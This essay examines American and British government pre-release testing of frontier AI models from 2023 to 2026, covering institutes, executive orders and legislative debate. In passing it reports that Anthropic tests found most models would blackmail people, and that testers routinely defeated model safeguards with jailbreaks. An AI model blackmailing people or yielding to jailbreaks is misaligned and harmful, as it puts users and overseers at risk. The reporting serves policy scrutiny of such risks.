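Neither model was a dramatic advance on its predecessors. Claude solved 13 of the 40 American hacking challenges, while the best earlier model solved 14. OpenAI's o1 solved 18, including three on cryptography that no other model had solved. In biology, the American testers found that Claude on its own mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice questions about research tasks, but sometimes beat them when given specialist biology software. The British institute withheld its biology findings for both models.

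The most worrying result concerned safeguards. When the American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, Claude in most cases gave answers it should have refused. The British testers, who also used jailbreaks of their own, routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes stressed that other companies' models had the same weakness and that a developer may have further protections outside the model. They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model. An agency with a veto would have had to decide whether to block one company's product over a flaw common to the whole industry.

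These scores also depended heavily on how the testers set up each test. In November the American testers gave the upgraded Claude 57% for improving other AI models. In December it was one of the comparison models for o1, and the best of those scored only 49%. On the British hacking tasks, none of the four comparison models used in December had scored above 36% in November, but one now reached 46%. The testers may have changed the prompts and tools they gave the models between the two rounds. They did adapt them for o1, because the version they received had trouble using tools.

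A law against any model that scored above 50% at improving other AI models would have banned the upgraded Claude in November and allowed it in December. The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. They also published a long technical report on the first test (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) so that outsiders could examine their methods.

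### Repeal and renaming

By the time the institutes published these results, Trump had won the election after promising to repeal Biden's order. The Republican platform of July 2024, quoted by Fortune (2024), said the order "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology's development. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that Biden should have worked with Congress first, and that by acting alone he had derailed growing support in both parties for legislation.

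Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed a replacement that told agencies to revise or rescind any actions they had taken under Biden's order that conflicted with American leadership in AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". It also said American AI must be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

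On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). But he also said this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

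In June the administration removed "safety" from the US institute's name. Explaining the change in the US Department of Commerce statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had for too long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". At an AI industry dinner, he described the renamed institute, CAISI, as a place where people would "voluntarily go" for analysis and standards, according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

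The two joint tests offer little support for the charge of censorship. The institutes had tested models' skills in hacking, biology and software, and had published nothing on political bias or false information. The safeguard test comes closest to censorship, because someone has to decide which requests a model should refuse, and NIST acknowledged that this decision is often subjective. The American institute also had no power to regulate anyone. Lutnick's new priorities were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The institute had already tested for the first two, but he added some work on foreign systems, including a search for hidden backdoors in rival countries' AI.

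The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, confirmed that testing would continue. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan called on CAISI to work with frontier developers to evaluate their models for national security risks, such as new kinds of cyberattack and help with weapons of mass destruction. The plan also called on CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that CAISI cannot issue regulations, but thought that its evaluations might prompt other agencies to do so.

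OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements and later renegotiated them to fit the Action Plan, according to The Next Web. CAISI said its work with the two companies had uncovered vulnerabilities, which they then patched, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026). In that column, Carvao accused the administration of dismantling Biden's safety system and then rebuilding a version of it under pressure. The criticism is fair about the reporting duty and the rhetoric, but the voluntary tests had never stopped, and the Action Plan endorsed them nine months before CAISI signed up three more companies in May 2026.

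### What the critics opposed

The new administration could have closed the institute in January 2025 but kept it, along with its agreements and most of its areas of work. Some critics outside government may still have wanted less testing, but the people whose view prevailed in Washington accepted that officials should examine unreleased models when a company agrees.

Many of the objectors cared about the range of harms covered. Complaints about "Radical Leftwing ideas" and censorship make most sense as attacks on the parts of Biden's order that dealt with discrimination and equity. But those objections cannot fully explain the repeal, because Trump could have dropped those parts and kept section 4.2, which was mostly about weapons and hacking. Mehra had proposed something similar that same month. The administration also continued testing for political content in models' output, telling CAISI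 to check Chinese models for it.

The distinction between compulsory and voluntary measures explains the pattern better, since the administration ended a reporting duty and kept a testing agreement that dealt with much the same dangers. The reporting duty applied to every company above the threshold and covered models still in training, whereas until May 2026 CAISI had agreements with only two developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI could release a model without telling the government anything about it in advance. It is unclear whether this lack of notice did any harm, but it gave officials less chance of finding out.

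Critics opposed compulsion for different reasons. Thierer and Chilson objected that the president had imposed it without Congress, and a new statute would meet that objection. A statute would not satisfy Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which also complained about the burden and the risk to trade secrets. This difference helps explain how Hawley, a Republican, could propose a compulsory testing law eight months after his party's president had abolished a much lighter duty.

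The administration's dislike of compulsion also had limits. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth was probably invoking Title I, which lets the government force a company to accept contracts. That power is far more coercive than the reporting requirement Republicans had called overreach.

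Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, added that Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all. Mace had warned in 2024 that the powers Biden claimed had no logical end date. Her warning was sound, although it was a Republican administration that tried to extend those powers.

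## London, 2023 to May 2026: voluntary testing and the bill that never came

Britain began with voluntary testing and still relied on it in May 2026. A Conservative government and then a Labour one said the most powerful models would eventually need binding rules, but neither introduced a bill to create them.

### What the companies agreed at Bletchley Park

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI Safety Summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from AI companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that they recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. Companies remained responsible for testing their own models, and governments accepted a growing role in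 seeing that outsiders tested them too.

The document contains no promise by any company to give AISI a model, and it sets no deadline or penalty for refusing. It gives governments the role of testing models "developed within their countries", and most frontier developers are American. On a literal reading, the US government had a better claim than Britain to test OpenAI's next model. Governments that tested a model would plan to share the results with other countries where it was on sale, if they could do so safely.

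Ministers described a firmer commitment than the published text contains. A week later, the government told the Commons that it had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). In February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) described the companies as having "committed to sharing the most powerful AI models with governments for testing". The companies may have promised more at the meeting than the published text records, but that text alone cannot show that a company broke a promise by withholding a model.

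### Sunak's reasons for waiting

Rishi Sunak had explained his policy a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies developing it, and that they were competing to build the best models quickest. He did not want to rely on them "marking their own homework", and he thought only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

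Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate" AI. His government had a presumption in favour of innovation, he said, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would therefore build its own expertise first. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, which became AISI, and he said that AI companies had trusted Britain with "privileged access" to their models.

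In its February 2024 paper, the government accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, and made a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop highly capable general-purpose AI. But it warned that acting before officials understood the risks would deprive the country of some of AI's benefits and leave it less able to adapt. The Conservatives thus presented voluntary testing as preparation for a law. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported this approach, which placed no new legal duties on them.

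Not knowing what AI models can do is a good reason not to write detailed safety rules, because a law passed in 2023 might have prescribed tests that were useless a year later. It is a much weaker reason not to require access, because a government can order companies to let officials find out. The better argument for a voluntary system was that companies were already cooperating, so AISI could start work at once instead of waiting for Parliament, but that argument holds only while the companies keep cooperating.

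### The dispute over access

By February 2024 the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault, the Financial Times reported in a story relayed by China Daily. People close to the companies pointed out that the law did not require them to change or delay a product because of the tests, and urged the institute to work faster.

MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* quotes the government's reply that if AISI found risks, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". Yet AISI said the same month that it took no responsibility for release decisions. A company reading both statements could not easily tell whether a bad result was advice or an instruction. A statute would at least have had to settle this and set a time limit for the tests.

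AISI also acknowledged that it lacked the capacity to test "all released models" and said it would concentrate on the most advanced. Marc Warner, chief executive of Faculty, which had worked with AISI on its early tests, thought the institute should set standards that other governments and companies could test against.

In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, cautiously repeated the claim in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The MPs wrote that, if true, it would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to win public trust. They asked the next government to say which models AISI had tested before release, what it had found, and whether any developer had declined to make changes. They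 also asked it to name any company that had refused access and to publish the company's reasons.

The committee's chair, Greg Clark, went further in a press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, saying the summit had produced "an agreement that developers would submit new models" to AISI. If he was right, three companies may have been breaking a promise, though they may still have been negotiating terms or had nothing new to submit. If the summit's published statement was the whole agreement, they had promised nothing that specific.

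OpenAI and Meta declined to comment to the Financial Times, so most of the companies' side comes from unnamed sources. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, gives two further reasons for caution. Developers feared espionage and leaks if they opened their models to several countries. Other governments might also ask for deep access, for example to a model's parameters or training data, if Britain demanded it.

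Access seems to have improved later that year. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported officials' claim that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because AISI was "world leading". The officials wanted to work with more companies and expected the promised legislation to make that easier. The joint tests that AISI and its American counterpart published that November and December confirm that Anthropic and OpenAI were by then sharing models before release.

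The government never published the list the committee had asked for. In January 2025 it replied that many details were commercially sensitive, according to a summary by the lawyer Tom Whittaker in *Governance of AI*. A year later Narayan received a written question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their newest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. He answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing.

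Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company may refuse to cooperate if officials reveal its release plans. But Parliament cannot check whether the voluntary system works if the government generally refuses to say who takes part, even after a model is on sale. Ministers also chose not to use publicity, one of the few sanctions a government has against a company that has broken no law.

### Labour's promise

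Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney reports in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) that Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, wanted to put the voluntary codes into law and "require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data", and that in late July 2024 he promised to consult on the proposals "shortly".

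The codes included commitments that 16 companies had made at a summit in Seoul that May. The companies had pledged to assess their models' risks, decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and plan what to do if a model exceeded it. According to press reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, the bill would make such commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, one that works at some distance from ministers.

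The government published neither a bill nor a consultation, so we don't know exactly what companies would have had to do. The official descriptions suggest fairly mild requirements. A duty to release safety data resembles the reporting duty President Biden imposed in 2023. The law firm Wiggin quoted the government as saying that a statutory footing would strengthen AISI's role "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers". The bill could therefore have secured AISI's legal status without giving it the power to require companies to hand over their models.

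In January 2025 the government still intended to legislate, and Whittaker expected the consultation that spring. In February Britain joined the US in refusing to sign the closing declaration of the Paris summit, and Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities on which the team had "always focussed", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

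But when Sunak announced the institute, he said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The change therefore narrowed the institute's stated purpose, even if its staff had mostly worked on security from the start. It also made the institute harder to attack as a censor, the charge Howard Lutnick made when he renamed its American counterpart four months later. It did not change AISI's powers.

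Reports then began to diverge from ministers' statements. Computing's *IT Essentials* relayed a Guardian story in which a Labour source described the bill as "properly in the background". But on 8 July 2025 Feryal Clark, a technology minister, responded to a written question about whether the government would make testing before release mandatory by saying that it "will bring forward AI legislation" and deliver on its manifesto commitment. She did not say whether the legislation would include compulsory tests.

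Liz Kendall replaced Kyle that September, and Narayan became AI minister. On 28 October he answered a similar question, which asked him to assess how mandatory testing would affect the risk to the public. He described AISI's voluntary work but did not give the assessment. He also left out legislation, which Clark had mentioned in her answer sixteen weeks earlier.

In early December Kendall "all but" confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting. Ministers would instead use the Online Safety Act against some harms, amend a crime bill to deal with AI-generated child abuse material, and continue AISI's work. The two legal measures concern harmful content. Britain would still rely on the companies' consent when dealing with hacking and biological weapons, the dangers that had originally justified government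 testing.

Ministers' stated reasons for this approach were mostly about regulators and growth. In January 2025 the government said existing regulators were usually best placed to write rules for AI, because they understood how people used it in their own sectors. But it said this alongside its promise to legislate for the most powerful models, so the argument alone cannot explain why it dropped the promise. Narayan later added that "static forms of regulation" might not suit a technology that changes so quickly.

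Other people have said the government held the bill back because it wanted to stay close to Washington. The timing fits, since the consultation slipped after Trump won. The Tony Blair Institute had warned in September 2024 that the American election could affect how US companies and policymakers received a British bill. By early 2026 Lord Rook had heard rumours that ministers' eagerness for a technology deal with the US was weakening their ties with other countries. When he put this to Narayan, the minister called the US a key ally but listed the other governments he had been meeting. This evidence is circumstantial, and a government that was short of parliamentary time or unsure what to put in the bill might have done the same.

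### Narayan before the human rights committee

Lord Rook asked his question on 25 February 2026, when Narayan gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Several witnesses had told the committee that the best time to prevent harm is while a company is designing and developing a system. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked how Britain managed risk at that stage. Narayan pointed to laws that apply to any technology, such as data protection and equality law, and to AISI's work with developers before release.

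Chakrabarti then asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system if they discovered a serious risk in advance. His main example was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. The Act governs only that use of AI, and would not stop a company from releasing a model that could hack into a bank. Chakrabarti told him that three regulators had appeared before the committee and none had the power to say a new AI product should not be used, which Narayan did not dispute.

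When Chakrabarti raised the approval of medicines, Narayan instead compared AI with the internet and called AI a general-purpose way of analysing large amounts of data. The comparison is fair in one respect, since people use both for almost everything, so an official could not approve either for a particular purpose.

But a frontier model, unlike the internet, has a single manufacturer that can submit it for testing before launch, and AISI already tests such models before release, as Narayan emphasised. His comparison is therefore a reason not to license every use of AI, but it has little bearing on whether a company should have to submit a new model for testing. Britain could require testing without giving anyone a veto over release.

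Narayan also mentioned an exception to his approach, under which developers would face a distinct criminal liability over models' ability to create child sexual abuse material. The government was thus willing to make law about what a model can do, not only about how people use it, when it considered the harm serious enough. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would seem to meet the same standard, although it is harder to define in law because the same knowledge has legitimate uses in medicine.

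Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether the government had completed a review of gaps in AI regulation, which her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, replied that he had "not seen a single look" at gaps across the whole field. His department had examined particular harms and found that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had done the same. Since he has not seen a full survey, it is hard to be confident that existing regulators cover AI adequately.

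Onwurah also asked about AISI's December 2025 report, in which testers had defeated the safeguards of every system they tried, and whether the institute would get the statutory footing the government had promised thirteen months earlier. Narayan said he would never claim to feel "deeply confident" about the risks, but that AISI's access to unreleased models was unparalleled in the world. He said he had seen no reason to think changing the institute's design would improve that access, but he would keep the question under review.

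His defence rested on combining tests before release with enforcement afterwards. Companies can fix problems that AISI finds, and the prospect of a fine or a lawsuit gives them a reason to do so. But even if AISI learns of a danger in time, it cannot make the company act, and a regulator that can punish the company usually has to wait until the company has broken the law. That delay may be tolerable for a discriminatory recruitment tool, because a court can compensate the applicants, but compensation is a poor remedy for a cyberattack on hospitals.

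### The case for legal powers

Olney and the Tony Blair Institute both wanted Parliament to establish AISI in law, but they meant different things by it. Olney wanted AISI to have "the regulatory powers necessary" to deal with the most advanced systems. She argued that the dangers were no longer hypothetical, citing tests in which Anthropic found that most models, including its own, would blackmail people.

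The Tony Blair Institute wanted an independent technical body without regulatory powers. Companies share sensitive information with AISI partly because it cannot punish them, and the institute expected them to trust AISI less if it became a regulator. Independence would also protect it from ministers. The institute cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which lost effectiveness because it never became independent of government as planned.

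Under this plan, AISI would monitor whether companies kept their commitments and publish what it found, but leave enforcement to others. A new regulator might eventually take that on, and until then ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, with safeguards against political misuse. Small developers would be exempt at first, and Britain would not repeat safety tests that another participating country had already done. Staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though the institute stressed that contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it.

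Separating the tester from the enforcer only partly answers the worry about trust, because a company will still be careful about what it shows AISI if the findings can lead to a fine. The plan also gives ministers a role in punishing individual companies, which will concern anyone who fears political control of AI.

The paper acknowledged that Britain could achieve little alone. Companies develop most AI elsewhere, so a rule that only delayed a model's release in Britain would do little to make the model safer. Fines have limited effect on companies' behaviour, and Britain could hardly block a release worldwide. The paper cited the lack of similar American rules as a reason to regulate the use of AI, rather than the models, for the time being. It still supported including enforcement powers in the bill, mainly to show companies that compliance mattered and to prepare for stronger rules later.

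These limits are a stronger argument against a British veto than against a right to test. If AISI finds a flaw before release and the developer fixes it, users everywhere benefit, wherever the company is based. Narayan's strongest point is that companies already give AISI this access voluntarily. A legal duty would matter most if a company stopped cooperating or a new developer never started. Without one, Britain would have no right to see the model before release, and the public might not know that AISI had asked.

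MPs returned to the subject on 20 May 2026, shortly after the King's Speech set out the government's programme for a new session of Parliament. Westminster Brief records that the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked Narayan to review the voluntary approach. She said AISI's pre-release analysis of models had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. She added that even Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, now wanted mandatory vetting. Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law.

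Grok is an awkward example for both of them. AISI concentrates on weapons and hacking, so making its existing tests compulsory might not have prevented the images, although Kyle had listed child sexual abuse among its concerns. Enforcement after release did not prevent the images either.

The Liberal Democrat spokesperson then asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Narayan did not mention a bill in his answer, but said the government had a clear strategy, the AI opportunities action plan, and had delivered 75% of it.

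## April to June 2026: the White House order on early access to models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Twelve days earlier he had refused to sign an almost identical text, because he thought it would get in the way of America's lead over China. Trump had spent his first year back in office removing requirements on AI developers, but his officials now wanted a review, mainly because of one model.

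### Why Mythos changed minds

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but declined to release it to the public because of its hacking abilities. According to the company's description, quoted in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* by the Washington think tank CSIS, a user could direct the model to find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and the model could combine several flaws into one sophisticated attack. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it.

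Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, and some people dismissed the announcement as publicity. Outside tests supported the company. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) cites AISI's finding that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a job that would take people 20 hours. In this case, government testing made a danger that the developer had already found much harder to dismiss, but it fell short of the early warning that supporters had promised.

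Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon became worried about the banks and called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Anthropic meanwhile let a small group of technology companies and banks use the model to strengthen their defences through Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon offered selected companies and agencies a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5 Cyber, so Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos could not contain the danger for long.

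The government had no settled procedure for controlling early access to models. According to press accounts collected by Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, the White House cited national security when it blocked Anthropic from admitting more companies to Glasswing, but it did not examine OpenAI's programme as closely. Kahn called this a kind of ad hoc licensing for one model. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had declared a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of the company's models. Officials who disliked Anthropic could therefore restrict its best product without citing a rule.

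### May 2026: new agreements and talk of approval

Reports appeared on 4 May that the administration was considering some form of review before release. The next day CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, a role Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given it. NIST also mentioned a task force through which specialists from other agencies give regular feedback. Axios noted that Chris Fall had just become CAISI's director after Collin Burns, who used to work at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out four days into the job.

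The agreements did not settle what should happen if a test revealed another model like Mythos. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which companies would release such models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

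That would have been licensing, which Altman proposed in 2023 and Trump's supporters in the technology industry had fought ever since. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

There was also no known way to meet Hassett's standard. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, made this point two days later in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026). Unlike a drug, a model has too many possible uses for anyone to test them all. Developers have full access to their own models and still cannot eliminate hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact. Lyons therefore doubted that officials could certify a model as safe, which AISI does not try to do.

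The argument is strong against certificates of safety but much weaker against testing for a particular danger. A tester who watches a model complete a 32-step attack knows that it can do so, though a failed attempt would be much weaker evidence that it can't.

Some of Trump's most loyal supporters wanted to go as far as Hassett. On 18 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published details of a letter from more than 60 of them, including Steve Bannon. They compared advanced AI with nuclear systems and aviation, and asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous models before release. By then, even the officials who favoured testing had backed away from approval.

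### The signing Trump called off

The order officials drafted was far milder than anything Hassett or Bannon had described. The leaked text, printed in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, let a company choose whether to give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 90 days before sharing it with other partners. A separate clause ruled out any licensing requirement.

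Bessent, who was leading much of the response to Mythos, wanted the order signed. OpenAI supported it, according to the news site Semafor, and Anthropic had indicated that it did too. Bannon's group also urged Trump to sign, although the draft disclaimed the power the group wanted. Other companies lobbied to cut the 90 days to 14. Inside the government, the Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing, while the intelligence agencies competed for that role.

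The main opponent was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until late March. Semafor reported that the opponents found allies in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council. Hassett ran that council and had floated the strictest version of the policy, but he had colleagues who resisted the mildest version.

The White House invited company leaders to a ceremony on the afternoon of 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had called the president that morning without telling officials. Earlier in the week he had attended briefings on the order and reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose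 companies develop competing models, had also called Trump to object. But according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk wrote that he spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He also called it a "blocker", although, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, companies would not have had to submit their models. Sacks made a better argument, reportedly warning that voluntary review would work as a licence in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. A disclaimer in an executive order is a weak answer to the second worry, because the next president can replace the order by signing a new one, as Trump had done with Biden's.

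Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the proposal within days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that their models were only becoming more powerful and that it could not put off a decision forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks taking part by phone. Trump approved a 30-day version that night and signed it the next day without a ceremony. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it.

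The section on early access cuts the leaked draft's 90 days to 30 and adds the secretary of commerce to the people whom the responsible agencies must consult. The other changes are minor wording. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary, and credits him and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, with pushing for the clause against licensing. But the May draft already contained both, so any victory on those points came before the cancellation. The industry's gain from the cancellation was the 60-day reduction. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

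### What the order provides

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own defences. It directs agencies to secure their networks and hire more cybersecurity staff. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and officials can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the arrangement for early access to models. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, while CISA helps to defend civilian ones.

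Officials must start by devising a classified test of models' hacking abilities and setting a threshold for it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to learn how its model scored or how close it came to the threshold.

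The NSA, like AISI, has good reason to keep its test secret. Developers who knew the questions might manipulate the results, and an enemy might learn from them which attacks American officials fear most. But the government could describe the threshold in general terms without revealing any questions. If the threshold stays secret, a company planning next year's model cannot tell whether the order will apply to it.

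The choice of the NSA is also odd, because Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's point of contact. Kahn observed that CAISI's staff do not necessarily have the clearances or specialist hacking knowledge of the intelligence agencies. But the NSA has little practice in explaining its decisions to the public. Its test also covers only cyberattack, so the order would not apply to a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon but had ordinary hacking skills. CAISI might still test such a model under its own agreements.

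Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model due for release on 1 March, decides to take part. It first asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model. The order sets no deadline for the answer. If Heron is covered, the company can give officials access to it for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. The company and the government then choose trusted partners together, perhaps a bank or an electricity supplier, which receive Heron before the general public so that they can strengthen their defences.

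The order places the 30 days before the company's planned release to "other trusted partners", although press reports mostly described them as a period before public release. Nothing in the order limits how long those partners may have the model before the public does. Heron's customers could therefore wait well over a month even if everyone keeps to the terms. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, pointed out another gap in an interview, *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* (Tews, 2026). The order doesn't specify calendar days or business days, and 30 business days is six weeks. It also doesn't mention foreign testers, so it is unclear whether AISI could examine Heron in the same period or would have to wait until afterwards.

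The last part of section 3 bars reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits section 3 but not the powers officials hold under other laws, which section 5 of the order expressly preserves. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so if officials kept Heron for 45 days, its developer could not sue them for breaking the order. The developer could only withdraw, which would protect it only if the government didn't punish it for leaving. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" but feared that officials could use its vague terms against companies they were clashing with, such as Anthropic.

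The president may have had little choice about making the framework voluntary. Ball and Frazier found no law that clearly allowed Trump to compel companies to submit models. They thought courts would probably reject the use of emergency economic powers or the Communications Act of 1934. They also doubted that the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to require reports from companies, could compel a company to hand over a working model.

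CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because the five leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. That is right about the government's access to models, but the NSA's power to decide which models the order covers and the government's role in choosing who receives them early were both new.

### The case that review costs America its lead

Sacks objected most bluntly to delay a few days after the signing. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." He was attacking the idea of an "FDA for AI". In the same interview he acknowledged the danger, saying Mythos was on the level of a cyber weapon. But on his podcast in May he had argued that approval before release would solve "a problem that didn't really exist", because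 Anthropic and its rivals were already keeping such models from the public.

Castro sets out the objection in more detail in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Companies often develop a new model within months, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. An American approval rule would not bind developers abroad, some of whom publish open-weight models. Castro therefore expects the rule to hold back American companies while doing little to keep dangerous abilities from criminals. He compares it with attempts to restrict encryption in mainstream American products, since determined criminals can get encryption elsewhere. He thinks the underlying problem is the insecure software that hospitals, banks and utilities run, and that the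 remedy is to fix it.

Lyons was more concerned with competition. Like Andreessen, he expected the cost of approval to favour large firms. He also thought companies meeting the same requirements would tend to build similar products. He preferred to let companies regulate themselves, with lawsuits to punish those that cause harm.

Both men were arguing against compulsory approval, which the order says it does not impose. Castro wanted Congress to give CAISI more money and thought its partnerships with companies were a better model than a mandate. Their arguments count against the order only if voluntary review becomes approval in practice or delays releases long enough to matter. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, concluded on 26 June in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that voluntary review does become approval in practice.

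### How much time a review takes

Neil Chilson, who had criticised Biden's order in Congress, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, or one every 15 days. If every release were reviewed, officials would have about six models under review at any moment with a 90-day review, two with a 30-day review, and one with the 14-day review that some companies wanted.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into a single score, gives a rough idea of how much progress is made during the wait. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles it, found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises about 1.2 points in 30 days and about 3.5 in 90.

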